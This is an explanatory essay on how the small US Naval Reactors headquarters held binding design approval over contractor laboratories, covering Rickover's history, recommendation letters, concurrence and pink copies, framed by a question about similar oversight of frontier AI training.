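# How a small headquarters staff held design approval over thousands of contractor engineers in US naval nuclear propulsion, and whether one office could do the same for frontier AI training

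## Who does what in the US naval reactor program?

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program develops, builds and maintains the nuclear reactors that power US Navy submarines and aircraft carriers. Hyman G. Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, ran the office in charge of it, Naval Reactors, from its start in 1948 until 1982. Contractors do most of the technical work. Two laboratories with several thousand employees design and analyze the reactors, manufacturers make the parts, and shipyards install them. A few hundred government staff in Washington approve or reject the laboratories' proposals. Whether a government office could hold the same power over the training of the most capable AI models depends first on what Naval Reactors does itself and what it leaves to others.

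A naval reactor plant makes steam using heat from splitting uranium atoms. Each split also releases a few neutrons, which split more atoms, so the reaction keeps itself going. Rods of neutron-absorbing metal slide between the fuel elements to slow or stop it. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) explains that water suits such a reactor well because it cools the fuel, slows the neutrons enough for the reaction to continue, and carries the heat to where it can do work. Pumps circulate the water between the reactor and a steam generator, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generator, it heats a separate loop of water, which turns to steam and drives the turbines. Water that has passed through the reactor is radioactive, and separating the loops keeps that radioactivity away from the rest of the machinery.

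All this is harder on a warship. According to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*, the program's standards are stricter than those for civilian reactors because the parts have to survive battle shock, run quietly, sit close to the crew and cope with frequent, rapid changes of power. The reactors are also operated by sailors rather than physicists. In the new Columbia class of missile submarines, the reactor core has to last as long as the ship, so a design mistake could remain in service for decades.

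### The parties

When the program needs a new part, such as a valve for the radioactive loop, one of two laboratories designs it: the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory near Pittsburgh or the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory near Schenectady, New York. The government owns both and pays contractors to run them. In the early decades, Westinghouse ran Bettis and General Electric ran Knolls. Fluor Marine Propulsion took over both in 2018, along with a site in New York that houses a training reactor and one in Idaho that handles spent fuel. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* listing, Bettis leads on the Ford class of aircraft carriers, and Knolls leads on the Virginia and Columbia classes of submarines.

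Neither laboratory works for anyone else. The space agency NASA (2003), which was comparing its own safety practice with the Navy's, also found that the companies running them worked for their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses or incentive awards. A company on those terms earns nothing extra by getting a design through quickly, and loses no bonus when Washington sends one back. (A Naval Reactors manager signed for the accuracy of NASA's description. It is a good guide to how the program is supposed to work, and a weaker one to how often it falls short.)

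Bechtel Plant Machinery, rather than the laboratories, buys the major parts of the propulsion plant, including valves. It also helps design them and handles their quality control and delivery. It is a prime contractor, meaning that it works directly under contract to Naval Reactors, as does the company that runs the laboratories. The parts themselves come from manufacturers. NASA counted only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, usually on fixed-price contracts, and described many of them as basically captive because they sold so much of their output to the nuclear Navy. Heavy components take four to eight years to make.

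Two private shipyards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, build all the nuclear-powered ships. Four Navy yards share the work of overhauling, repairing and refueling them. Together the six yards employ about 70,000 people. Crews then operate the ships. According to the Department of Energy's latest budget papers, there are 96 reactor plants, in 66 submarines, 11 carriers and three research, development and training platforms. Crew members stay with a plant for two or three years at a time, and the captain of an operating ship writes to the director of Naval Reactors every quarter. NASA found that crews also have a say in design, because they are the people most likely to notice when a valve sticks.

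Two groups of government staff oversee this chain. Field offices at the laboratories, shipyards and training sites monitor the work on site. Their staff belong to the headquarters organization. Senior people from Washington run the offices, and often return afterwards to the top technical posts. In 2003 the field office at each laboratory had about 70 staff, and the one at each shipyard had between 6 and 20.

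The other group is headquarters. Its engineers write the specifications and manuals that every design and procedure has to meet, and they make all the major technical decisions on design, procurement, operation, maintenance and training. The structure is flat. In 2003 about 25 section heads in Washington reported straight to the director. Some led a technical subject, such as materials or fluid systems, and others were project officers responsible for a class of ship. There were generally no more than two levels below them, down to the cognizant engineer, who handles a given subject day to day. The laboratories had many of the same technical groups, so a valve designer at Bettis would normally have a counterpart in Washington.

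Contractors, rather than headquarters, design components such as valves. In the early 1950s they did the calculations, drawings and tests, and the Washington office had no drawing boards or test equipment, as Rickover intended. But the office did more than pass papers between people who knew more than it did. Naval Reactors "decided and directed", Duncan writes of 1957. Duncan was a government historian who worked from an office inside headquarters and plainly admired Rickover, so his account should be read with some caution. The Department of Energy's present account agrees with him on this point.

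Headquarters is also the customer, responsible for delivering working propulsion plants to the Navy as well as for their safety. It has no separate safety department because each section head answers for the safety of his or her own subject. An engineer who holds up the valve therefore also delays a plant that the office has to deliver.

### Two departments, one director

Naval Reactors belongs to both the Department of Energy and the Navy. Within Energy it is part of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also looks after nuclear weapons. Within the Navy it is a directorate of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains ships. Broadly, the Energy side is responsible for designing and developing reactors and the Navy side for operating them safely. President Reagan fixed the arrangement in Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover retired. Congress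 kept the order in force by statute in 1984 and 1999, and restated the provision in December 2025. Under the wording now in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* section, the order stands "until changed by law", so a later president cannot withdraw it alone. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, and in the text held by the Reagan Library (1982) the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can shorten or extend it only if both agree. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* section, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration has no authority over the functions that the order gives to the director. Every director since Rickover has been a four-star admiral, according to the alumni *History of Naval Reactors*. One, John Richardson, left in 2015 after three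 years to become the Navy's senior officer. William Houston has been director since 2024.

### How many people

The Washington office has always been small. At the end of 1957 it had 126 people, including support staff and officers on temporary assignment. In 1980 it had 359, from engineers to clerks, and there were also 17 field offices. By 2003 it had about 380, of whom 300 were engineers, and another 240 people worked in the field.

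Rickover was responsible for 152 reactors in 1979. In 2003 the program had 103, but its headquarters staff was slightly larger. The size of the staff therefore depends on more than the number of reactors running.

Most of the people work in the laboratories, which employed about 5,500 in 2003. That was about 18 laboratory employees for each of the 300 headquarters engineers, or about 9 for each of the 620 government staff, including those in field offices and support jobs.

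Both ratios need some care because the laboratory total includes technicians, administrators and others who are not engineers. In NASA's report, only "a majority" of the 5,500 are scientists and engineers. If that was a bare majority, there were about nine laboratory scientists and engineers for each headquarters engineer, not 18. But the count leaves out Bechtel Plant Machinery, the suppliers and the shipyards, all of which also send technical questions to Washington. It is fair to say that the program had thousands of contractor engineers, but not that they outnumbered headquarters engineers 18 to one.

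Recent figures are harder to use. The Department of Energy now puts the combined staff of Bettis and Knolls at nearly 8,000 engineers, scientists, technicians and support personnel, roughly 45 percent more than in 2003. On the government side, the department's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request now before Congress, provides for 246 full-time federal posts, compared with an average of 230 filled in fiscal 2025, and plans for 252 from 2028 on. The 246 covers both Washington and the laboratory field office, but it leaves out people on the Navy's payroll, who have always worked alongside Energy employees in the same office. It therefore cannot be used to calculate how many laboratory staff each government employee oversees, or compared with the 380 of 2003 to show that headquarters has shrunk.

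Salaries, training and expenses for those 246 government posts come to $71.8 million, or 3 percent of the $2.39 billion the Department is requesting. Almost all the rest goes to laboratories, research, spent fuel and new buildings.

### Approval, advice and inspection

Naval Reactors judges its contractors' engineering as well as administering their contracts. Small government offices often oversee large contractors, but mostly by administering the contract. In a typical development project of the 1950s, the government's project officer watched the schedule and the spending and might question a decision. He left the engineering alone, on the theory that the government had hired the experts because it lacked that expertise itself. Rickover assumed instead that the central office must know enough to judge the work. In 1980 Naval Reactors had a section of supply officers and civilians for business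 matters, and each technical section also handled its own orders, cost estimates and contract terms.

A contractor that wants to take a technical step, such as changing the alloy in a valve, must first get written approval from headquarters. The contractor sends a formal letter, called a recommendation, that proposes the step and gives the reasons. Headquarters consents only after the other engineers concerned have recorded their agreement, and it can also refuse or direct the contractor to do something else. Its decisions are binding and cover the substance of the engineering.

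Headquarters and the laboratories at Naval Reactors advise each other, and neither is bound by the other's advice. The director can ask the head of a laboratory for an independent opinion on a technical question and then decide against it. Headquarters engineers talk constantly to their counterparts at the laboratories, and if one of them voices a doubt about an alloy over the telephone, that is not an order. Keeping advice separate from orders has never been easy. In the early 1950s, Rickover's staff could suggest and object as sharply as they liked but could not give a contractor a direct order, because he wanted the contractor to stay responsible for the technical work. The contractors came to treat every suggestion as a command anyway. Rickover found this unacceptable, since a laboratory that merely obeys can no longer be held responsible for its judgment. Sometimes his own staff were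 at fault, because they had already settled on an answer and rejected one proposal after another until the laboratory came up with it.

Inspectors check whether work meets a requirement that has already been approved. The field offices do this every day, and headquarters also conducts its own audits. An inspector who finds a bad weld on the valve can report it, but Washington decides whether the welding specification was sensible. According to Duncan, a field representative around 1980 had to tell the contractor what was wrong but could not tell him how to fix it, because that would have taken over the contractor's job and relieved him of responsibility for it. The representative was still supposed to get things done, not just write reports, and Rickover remarked that the post called for "God-like qualities".

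At one site, an inspector could also stop the work. Naval Reactors was responsible for the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States, and the Duquesne Light Company operated it. Rickover kept a representative in the control room at all times, with authority to have the reactor shut down if he judged conditions unsafe. In about 25 years of operation the representatives stepped in twice, both times in 1958, once because the operators seemed to be cooling the reactor too fast and once over deficiencies in the nuclear instruments. Rickover took the rarity of these interventions as proof that a government representative in the control room was no great burden on a well-run company, and he gave the representatives much of the credit for the station's record. Some of his own engineers thought he overrated them and attributed Shippingport's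 success to the imagination and care that went into its design and construction.

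## How did government engineers gain the final say over the design?

In 1947 Rickover was a Navy captain with no staff of his own and no say over any reactor. He advised Admiral Earle Mills, head of the Bureau of Ships. The Atomic Energy Act barred the Navy from running an independent reactor project, so a nuclear submarine needed the consent of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had inherited the wartime bomb program. The Commission relied on an advisory committee, almost entirely physicists and chemists, who did not see the submarine as urgent.

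The fullest account of what happened next is in *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), a history that Rickover suggested and the Commission sponsored. Rickover told his staff and main contractors to open their files to the two historians, and his office checked the manuscript only for secrets and factual errors. But the historians had set out to find what made his methods work, and they tend to side with him in disputes.

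### Argonne's approval

At the end of 1947 the Commission decided to concentrate its reactor development at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Argonne's director, the physicist Walter Zinn, planned to study three ways of carrying heat out of a reactor (pressurized water, gas and liquid metal) and to pick the most practical before anyone began detailed engineering. Navy officers could come to Argonne to learn. The Navy proposed a single office that would act for both itself and the Commission, but in March 1948 the Commission's research director told Mills this was out of the question, and Mills gave way.

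Rickover thought the Navy would wait years on these terms, because Argonne would decide what to study, how many people to assign and when to stop. He wanted an industrial company to do the engineering from the start, under the Navy's technical direction. Zinn reasonably feared that companies would send mediocre engineers so early in the work. By late 1948 Argonne had designed at least six working reactors, while Westinghouse had built none.

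The Navy got a company to build its reactor by threatening to bypass the Commission. In August 1948 Mills signed a letter, drafted by Rickover, warning that the Navy would negotiate directly with industry if the Commission refused to act. Donald Carpenter, an industrial executive who chaired the committee linking the Commission with the armed forces, worked out a compromise. In December Westinghouse signed a contract to engineer and build Mark I, a submarine reactor plant on land.

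Under that contract, Argonne, acting for the Commission, would approve Westinghouse's working drawings, so Rickover did not have the final say. Zinn had modeled the arrangement on the wartime plutonium reactors, which du Pont had built while physicists in Chicago looked after the basic design. Rickover worried that people who had spent their careers on laboratory equipment would include laboratory features such as ease of measurement, when a submarine needed machinery that ran for months and that a sailor could reach to repair.

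His position improved in early 1949, when the Commission set up a division of reactor development with his group as one of its branches. He already ran the matching branch in the Bureau of Ships, so he could draft a request from one agency and the reply from the other, although collecting the signatures often took weeks. The Commission post gave him leverage over the laboratories, because Westinghouse's contract was with the Commission. The Commission also provided most of the money. Bovey's *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959* puts its share of the program's research and development funds at almost 90 percent in the late 1950s.

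Rickover used the post almost at once. Harold Etherington, who led Argonne's naval work, planned to keep comparing reactor types until September 1949. Rickover asked which type Argonne would pick if it had to choose immediately, framing the question so that he could expect only one answer. In a reply dated 21 March, Zinn named pressurized water, and Rickover took this as a decision. Still, the answer was Argonne's, and Etherington already thought water the most promising type. Choosing it then was a gamble, because the experts considered the choice premature and no other company was ready to take over if Westinghouse had to abandon the design.

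The full Westinghouse contract followed in July. The Commission's lawyer had concluded that nobody could list the tasks in advance, so the contract used broad language about a "spirit of partnership and friendly cooperation". Hewlett and Duncan write that it nevertheless gave Rickover clear authority over the important technical decisions. The loose wording suited him because he had bought electrical equipment for the Navy during the war and had come to believe that a purchase order guaranteed nothing unless the buyer watched the work every day. He moved the engineering of Mark I from Argonne to Bettis as fast as he could, and by November 1952 Argonne had dropped out of the project.

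### What the new authority meant in practice

Government offices ordinarily did not interfere in the engineering, a habit Hewlett and Duncan call "passive review". Rickover left the work to contractors only because Washington was an impractical place to do it. Each of his engineers answered to him for everything a contractor did in the engineer's area, and had to question whatever looked doubtful. A contractor who thought the questions were misguided could appeal to Rickover. But the contractor had to show that the equipment would work, which meant almost endless testing.

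Bovey, who once commanded a nuclear submarine, compares headquarters to an orchestra conductor who tells the violinist what to play but leaves the bowing to him. In the early 1950s, however, headquarters also had opinions on how contractors should do their work.

General Electric was the first contractor affected. In April 1949 a group at its Knolls laboratory suggested putting an experimental plant aboard a surface ship, running it at first on steam from an ordinary boiler and adding the reactor later. The group expected to need $54 million and almost a decade before it could build a submarine reactor with some confidence. Rickover rejected this as too complicated, too expensive and too slow. He wanted one plant on land with the reactor and steam machinery arranged as they would be inside a submarine, so that the engineers could not put off working out whether it would all fit.

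Knolls was also designing a civilian power reactor meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Rickover pushed for months to have that project finished or dropped so that its engineers could move to the submarine, but the decision was the Commission's. In March 1950 the Commission declined to build the reactor, after better data showed that it would probably not produce the extra fuel. Knolls turned to the submarine a few weeks later.

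The dispute over control rods at Westinghouse is a more detailed example of how a design came to be rejected. The rods had to move inside a sealed steel vessel full of hot, pressurized water. Giving each rod its own motor outside the vessel would require many leakproof openings in the wall. In 1950 Argonne proposed only two drive shafts, with racks and gears inside the vessel moving the rods in two groups, or "gangs". Headquarters distrusted the complexity of this design, but through the spring of 1951 nobody was sure that separate outside motors were practical either.

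By then Mark I was badly behind, and relations between Washington and Bettis were poor. Rickover proposed that engineers from both sides shut themselves in a room and, if necessary, sit in silence like Quakers until they could talk frankly. Six people, three from Bettis, including the chairman, and three representing Rickover, met at Bettis from 5 June 1951. After ten days they were talking freely, and Rickover gave them the control rod problem to settle. They concluded that the gang system would never be reliable, that nobody could maintain it once the reactor had run, and that Bettis would have to fit separate drives with outside motors and find a way to seal them. In Mark I's long test run in June 1953, the drives worked without trouble.

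Headquarters had raised the doubt, but settling it needed engineers from both sides. Headquarters was also not always right about larger technical choices. It backed General Electric's sodium-cooled reactor for the second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, alongside the water-cooled one in the Nautilus. Sodium reacts violently with water, and the steam generators leaked, first in the land plant in 1955 and then in the submarine. In November 1956 Rickover told the Commission that he would replace the Seawolf's reactor with a water-cooled one.

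### Zirconium

Rickover went beyond approving drawings when he fought over the supply of zirconium. The fuel in Mark I needed a metal covering that hot water would not corrode and that would absorb few neutrons. Zirconium seemed to absorb too many until late 1947, when Herbert Pomerance, a physicist at the Commission's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, found that most of the absorption came from hafnium, a similar element mixed in with it. Rickover committed himself to zirconium before anyone knew whether the purified metal would keep its other good qualities. Hardly any was available. In 1948 the Foote Mineral Company of Philadelphia made about 86 pounds of high-purity bar, at $135 to $235 a pound.

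In 1949 Rickover could not deal with zirconium producers himself because the Commission had given its New York office the job of buying the metal. Lawton Geiger, his representative in Pittsburgh, had to send requests through a chain of Commission offices that ran to New York and back to Washington. Rickover grew impatient with the pace, although his own staff had not yet decided exactly how pure the zirconium for Mark I had to be.

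In March 1950 Rickover asked the Commission's general manager and its director of reactor development, Lawrence Hafstad, for authority to deal with the producers directly. Hafstad was reluctant. He thought Rickover was pushing too fast and expected recent experiments at Oak Ridge to improve a rival process, which made a spongy form of the metal that did not yet resist corrosion well. Rickover argued that any delay threatened the schedule for Mark I, and in May the Commission gave him the authority.

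Rickover's staff surveyed everyone making or studying zirconium. On 11 July they reported that the best chance of supplying Mark I was a plant at Bettis using the existing high-purity method. Westinghouse had already submitted plans for one that could make 3,000 pounds a month, about 35 times what Foote had made in all of 1948. Two days later Rickover accepted the purity and corrosion standards that Argonne and Bettis had proposed, and authorized the plant. It was running a little over twelve weeks later in an existing building at Bettis.

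Direct authority saved time. Four months passed between Rickover's appeal and his approval of the plant, and getting permission took two of them. The technical judgment still came largely from the contractors, who wrote the standards and the plans. Headquarters compared the alternatives, made the decision and cleared away the paperwork.

The case is weaker evidence that the Commission's route would have failed. Hewlett and Duncan think it would eventually have produced a satisfactory process. Bovey reports that in 1955 the Commission signed contracts with three producers for 2.2 million pounds a year at $4.80 to $8 a pound. Those contracts came too late for Mark I and followed five years of work to which Rickover's program had contributed, so we can't tell from them how the New York office would have done alone. The new plant did not put Mark I back on schedule either. In the spring of 1951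 Bettis had pure zirconium but still could not reliably make fuel elements from it.

Unlike Rickover, Hafstad also had to divide scarce materials and skilled people among several reactor projects. He could not have done this if every project had taken charge of its own suppliers.

### How the contractors took it

Engineers at Bettis complained of "fire drills", which began when someone in Washington spotted an error and telephoned. Charles Weaver, who ran Bettis, feared that Rickover himself might call next and summoned his senior people, sometimes for days. Often another crisis arose before the committee on the first had finished. The six engineers who met in 1951 blamed Washington for treating every problem as an emergency and Bettis for dropping its regular work without asking whether the problem deserved it.

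Bettis engineers resented more than the interruptions. They looked for hidden motives in criticism from Washington, and many believed that headquarters forced technical decisions without enough data. The six concluded that this belief was wrong and came from the way headquarters delivered its demands. Three of them worked with Rickover, so their conclusion is not fully independent. Rickover had hurried the 1949 choice of pressurized water past the people studying it, which shows why someone might have believed the charge.

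Westinghouse put up with government control of the design because its president, Gwilym Price, feared that General Electric had a head start in atomic energy and hoped for a share of a future market in power stations. He set up a separate division that worked only on atomic energy. The shipyard Electric Boat had stronger reasons, since it was building highway bridges to stay in business. Rickover had first asked the Navy's own yard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, to work on one of the two submarines. When the commander there said he could not spare the people, Rickover picked up the commander's telephone and called Electric Boat.

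General Electric did not need Rickover in the same way. It ran the Commission's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, which the government could not do without, and its president regarded him as one customer among many. Rickover later described the company's attitude as "Give us money, do not bother us, and we will do the job." In 1951 the company gave him two days' notice before reorganizing Knolls. Some people at Knolls took the constant criticism as a sign that the Navy did not really want the submarine built. In January 1952 the headquarters officer for the project wrote of "mutual suspicion and distrust". Rickover tried another Quaker meeting, which broke up after a few sessions.

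Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* gives close oversight part of the credit for building the first reactor on schedule, but the submarine came closer to its schedule than the reactor did. Headquarters had wanted the Mark I reactor in operation by 1 May 1952, and it first sustained a chain reaction on 30 March 1953. The Nautilus was ready for sea trials on 17 January 1955, about two weeks after the date Rickover had set more than five years earlier. General Electric's land plant did not run until that spring. General Electric had resisted Rickover's direction, while Westinghouse had accepted it, but General Electric had also started later and was working with sodium, so its resistance may not explain the delay. Hewlett and Duncan think the company's long fight with Rickover probably wasted effort on both sides.

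By October 1955, when Rickover approved the basic design of Knolls's next reactor, General Electric was submitting its designs to him, but it had still not agreed to devote the laboratory entirely to his work.

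## What needs written approval, and how is it given or refused?

A contractor needs written approval from headquarters for a new design, for a change to an approved design, and for a change to the specifications and procedures used to build, test, run and repair the plant. Headquarters rarely approves a whole reactor, as Rickover did with Knolls's basic design in 1955. The program developed 27 plant designs in the 55 years to 2003, so nearly everything headquarters approved was smaller, such as a new alloy for a valve or a reworded step in an operating procedure.

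### The technical requirements

Headquarters judges a proposal against the technical requirements, a library of specifications and manuals that its engineers have been adding to since the 1950s. The top-level specifications cover every aspect of design, construction, operation and maintenance, and the documents below them cover particular materials, systems and components. The library also includes prescribed methods for modeling a plant and analyzing its safety, and detailed test procedures that already account for the hazards. Safety rules are spread throughout the library rather than collected in one volume, so an engineer checking whether a valve is safe enough looks in the specifications for valves, materials and fluid systems. The manager responsible for a system or component holds the technical authority for it.

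Most of the requirements are classified, but NASA described their general character in 2003. Designers must provide enough layers of protection that several things would have to go wrong before the plant became unsafe. They must also give operators time to respond to a failure and to back each other up. Different groups separately analyze the safety of the same plant, which lowers the chance that everyone will miss the same weakness.

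Headquarters updates the specifications as ships and training reactors turn up problems. By 2003 it had more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation to draw on. It also encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reason for a technical decision. According to Duncan, Rickover complained at meetings with his section heads around 1980 that young engineers too often proposed changing a specification without understanding why it had been written, a problem these documents might help prevent. He also complained that they forgot sailors would be running the plant. Designers have to start from what already exists and depart from it only for a clear benefit. The laboratories usually prepare new operating procedures by marking up those from an earlier project.

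Naval Reactors also expects people to meet its requirements, whereas the space shuttle's requirements were closer to goals. Everyone knew that some parts of the shuttle would not meet them, and the program manager signed a waiver for each shortfall. Naval Reactors tried to set the fewest requirements that would make the plant safe, made sure that contractors could achieve them, and then interpreted them as strictly as possible. According to NASA, it kept departures to "an absolute minimum". The NASA team published no count of departures, so its account doesn't show how well the program kept to this policy.

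Headquarters starts the design of a new reactor by setting functional requirements. It might require spare pumps, for example, or a second set of isolation valves, which close off a length of pipe. It issues the requirements to both laboratories in a system specification, then chooses one to lead the design. The second laboratory leads on some components, and each offers ideas on the parts the other is designing. The second laboratory also independently reviews the details as the lead laboratory works them out. Headquarters approves the combined design. Bechtel Plant Machinery then buys all the hardware except the reactor core, which comes through Bettis.

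When NASA described this arrangement in 2003, Bechtel ran Bettis and Lockheed Martin ran Knolls, so the reviewers worked for a different company from the designers. Fluor Marine Propulsion now runs both laboratories. They can still check each other's work, but a Knolls engineer who finds fault with a Bettis design is now criticizing colleagues in the same company. That makes review by headquarters staff, whom the company does not employ, more important than it was then.

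### What the contractors approve themselves

Headquarters gives the prime contractors broad responsibility for designing and approving the critical processes their suppliers use. The program lists welding, casting, forging and heat treatment among its critical process skills. For the valve, then, headquarters controls the specification, and the contractor decides whether a foundry's method for casting the body is acceptable. Government inspectors at the supplier check the work against the requirements and procedures the prime contractor has approved.

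Responsibility for the tests on a new ship is more divided. Either the lead laboratory or the shipyard drafts a test procedure, the laboratory or the shipyard designing the ship concurs, and headquarters approves it. The laboratory then issues the approved procedure, and the shipyard prepares a version for use on board three months before the test. If the shipyard wants a change, it asks the laboratory, which can refuse on its own but must send the request to headquarters for approval if it supports the change.

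Some approvals are given at the shipyard. A joint test group, with one representative each from the shipyard, the field office, the crew and the lead laboratory, approves the documents for running the tests and accepts the results. Its decisions must be unanimous, so the field office's representative can block any of them. According to NASA's account, the group also approves changes to test and operating procedures, which seems to conflict with the route through the laboratory to Washington. Presumably the group approves only small changes itself, but NASA gives no rule for deciding which changes are small.

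The director keeps one approval for himself, which is whether a new reactor may sustain its first chain reaction. Before he gives it, a team from headquarters examines the crew's knowledge.

### Following one recommendation

An engineer at Bettis who wants to change the alloy in a valve on the radioactive loop has to write the recommendation without first asking headquarters whether it will agree, because each laboratory has to make its own technical assessment. This rule is hard to keep when engineers on both sides talk every day. Duncan records another of Rickover's complaints from around 1980, that his engineers, pressed for time, were working out proposed agreements with contractors before he had considered the matter.

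Bettis experts in all the related disciplines review the proposal first. If it involves a major technical change or could affect safety, it generally also goes to the laboratory's safety committee. The committee reports to the head of the laboratory, separately from the people doing the work. It can comment on a proposal but cannot approve or reject it. If the engineers responsible for the valve do not accept a comment, the head of the laboratory decides.

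A form attached to one unclassified letter, Bechtel Bettis' *Double Retort System for Materials Compatibility Testing* (2006), illustrates the paperwork. The author chooses what type of review to request from each person. Instructions in capitals tell reviewers to resolve their comments before they sign. The form also has a space for listing contributors and affected colleagues whom the author did not ask to concur, and for explaining why. The author can therefore leave out an awkward colleague, but has to put the omission in writing.

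If someone at Bettis prefers another solution, the recommendation to headquarters must describe it and explain why the laboratory is not proposing it. If the disagreement concerns reactor safety, the head of the laboratory must hear about it before the letter goes out. The author is also expected to send copies to everyone interested at Bettis, at the other prime contractors and at headquarters. The 2006 letter, which only reported on some furnace experiments, went to 35 people: 13 at Bettis, 12 at headquarters, six at Knolls, two in the Pittsburgh field office and two at Bechtel Plant Machinery.

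At headquarters the recommendation goes to the cognizant engineer for valves, who sends it to others for comment. For a problem with a component that carries fluid, they would normally include the section for that component, the section for fluid systems and the ship's project officer, and perhaps specialists in materials and reactor safety. In Rickover's day the review might also have covered finances, because he did not allow a technical decision without considering its effect on costs and contracts. The cognizant engineer often goes back to Bettis several times, and may talk to people there who did not help write the recommendation.

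The engineer then consults more experienced people in the group and decides on the reply, which is usually approval, approval with comment, or disapproval. This can be a heavy responsibility for someone fairly junior. Duncan found that young engineers drafted most of the office's correspondence.

The engineer writes the reply and "tissues" it, which means sending it around headquarters for review. A tissue is supposed to be the engineer's best attempt at a final letter, not a rough draft. The engineer chooses two lists of people to receive it. Those on the first list must concur before the letter can go out, and those on the second only receive copies. Nearly every letter needs at least one concurrence.

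The author chooses the reviewers but may not know everyone who should be included, so anyone who receives a copy can ask to join the first list or suggest someone else for it. Project officers have a particular duty to do so. For instance, if an engineer proposing a new alloy forgot to include the chemistry specialists, the project officer for the ship should notice.

### The pink copy

A pink copy of the tissue goes to the director at the same time. Rickover started this practice in July 1949, when he told the stenographers in his Washington office to give him a pink copy of everything they typed, finished or not. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he read the pinks at the end of each day and covered them with short comments, exclamation marks and insults. Many of the comments concerned grammar or vague wording, and the pinks were partly a way of teaching engineers to write. They also let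 him catch a poor answer to a laboratory before anyone committed the office to it in writing.

The pinks only worked if they reached Rickover unedited, so no section head or project officer was allowed to intercept or change one. He saw what the engineer had written, including parts that a more cautious boss might have taken out. The pinks reached him even when he was away from the office. After a submarine's sea trials, a messenger would be waiting at the dock with a briefcase full of office papers, and Rickover sometimes worked through his mail only hours after an operation.

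In 2003 the director, by then Admiral Frank Bowman, could still question any letter. If he did, the letter went on "hold" and could not leave the building until its author, usually together with the section head, had cleared it with him. He could also require people from other disciplines to review it. Letters he did not question could go ahead once the reviewers had concurred, so he did not have to sign every reply.

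A pink copy of every letter is a lot for one person to read, and NASA did not say how closely Bowman read his. Even Rickover sometimes only glanced at a recommendation from senior people he trusted and checked who had agreed to it. At other times he argued against the recommendation to find out whether they knew what they were talking about.

### Concurrence

Each engineer on the first list has to judge whether the action in the letter is satisfactory in their own discipline and whether it is suitable overall. The second judgment makes concurrence harder to give. A materials specialist who is satisfied that the new alloy will resist corrosion, but thinks that replacing hundreds of valves is a bad way to solve the problem, should not concur.

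The reactor safety section concurs or receives a copy whenever the author sees that safety is involved, and it has the same standing as the other sections. If a change would substantially alter what sailors do, a section that includes fleet officers on shore duty must also concur. Headquarters sometimes has a ship's crew try a new procedure under controlled conditions before it goes into general use.

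Reviewers take their objections to the author, and most disputes should be settled there or by the section heads. If a dispute isn't settled, the engineers who disagree write a dissent and the director hears it.

By this stage the letter's proposal may have changed since the first reviewers concurred. For example, the first reviewer may have agreed to the new alloy in every valve before the fifth persuaded the author to try it in one ship. The author must either tell everyone who has already concurred about any change of substance, or tissue the letter again from the beginning, with another pink for the director. The reply can go to Bettis only after that.

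Bettis had to wait all this time, and Rickover tracked the delay. Every morning he received a summary of how many letters were unanswered, how long they had been in the office, and who was supposed to answer them, along with the figures for earlier days. A section head with a large backlog could expect to be called in to explain it.

### Telephones, e-mail and urgent repairs

Official business is done by letter, and nobody may take an official action by e-mail. Engineers can exchange official information by telephone only if someone then formally documents it in writing.

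NASA did not record the reason for the ban on e-mail, but a plausible reason is that an engineer can send an e-mail without any concurrence and without the director seeing it. If Bettis could act on such a message, the tissues and pink copies would cover only the decisions that somebody had chosen to put in a letter. Rickover also believed that writing improved the decision. "Nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments," he said, because weaknesses that people miss in conversation become obvious on the page.

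A ship with a broken valve may not be able to wait for an exchange of letters. Headquarters has a separate process for sudden equipment problems, in which the contractor does not have to write a formal technical letter. The engineers still have to document the action, and it still needs all the reviews that a letter would have needed. The process saves time by reducing paperwork, and presumably by having everyone deal with the problem at once. NASA gives no figures for how long either route takes.

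### Refusal, direction and rework

After a plain approval, Bettis carries out its proposal. After an approval with comment, it can still do so but has to address the comment. For instance, headquarters might agree to the new alloy but ask for another test at a higher temperature. After a disapproval, Bettis has to leave the valve as it is or come up with another proposal.

Headquarters can also send a letter of direction, which tells the laboratory to do something it did not recommend. For example, headquarters might reply by telling Bettis to keep the old alloy and make the valve wall thicker, when nobody at Bettis had suggested a thicker wall. NASA noted that the headquarters action may be "substantially different" from the recommendation, but gave no rule for deciding when an approval with many comments has become a direction. The difference matters to the laboratory because under a direction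 it is carrying out somebody else's idea.

The laboratory, like a shipyard, is expected to raise any technical objection even after headquarters has given it a direction, so a letter of direction does not necessarily end the argument. This makes sense because the people at Bettis did the calculations and may know of a difficulty that headquarters missed.

A letter of direction is more honest than the early practice of rejecting proposals until the contractor guessed what Rickover's staff wanted. If headquarters has already decided, it can say so, and the file will show that the idea came from Washington.

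Rework usually means that the laboratory has to provide more evidence. The revised recommendation then goes through the whole route again, from the reviews at Bettis to the tissue in Washington. Because the fee is fixed, the company that runs the laboratory loses time but no money.

Outsiders can't tell how often headquarters refuses approval, because most letters about the reactors in submarines and carriers are classified. The refusals in the open record are mostly old, such as Rickover's 1949 rejection of the Knolls plan for an experimental plant aboard a surface ship.

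### A reactor for NASA

Some of the letters about a spacecraft are public. In the early 2000s NASA planned to use nuclear reactors to power deep-space missions under Project Prometheus, and Naval Reactors led the work on the reactor plant. According to a letter from Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, the first mission was to be the Jupiter Icy Moons Orbiter, and the plant would have to run for up to 15 years. The *Summary of NR Program Prometheus Efforts* puts the plant's output at 200 kilowatts of electricity, which would drive the spacecraft's thrusters.

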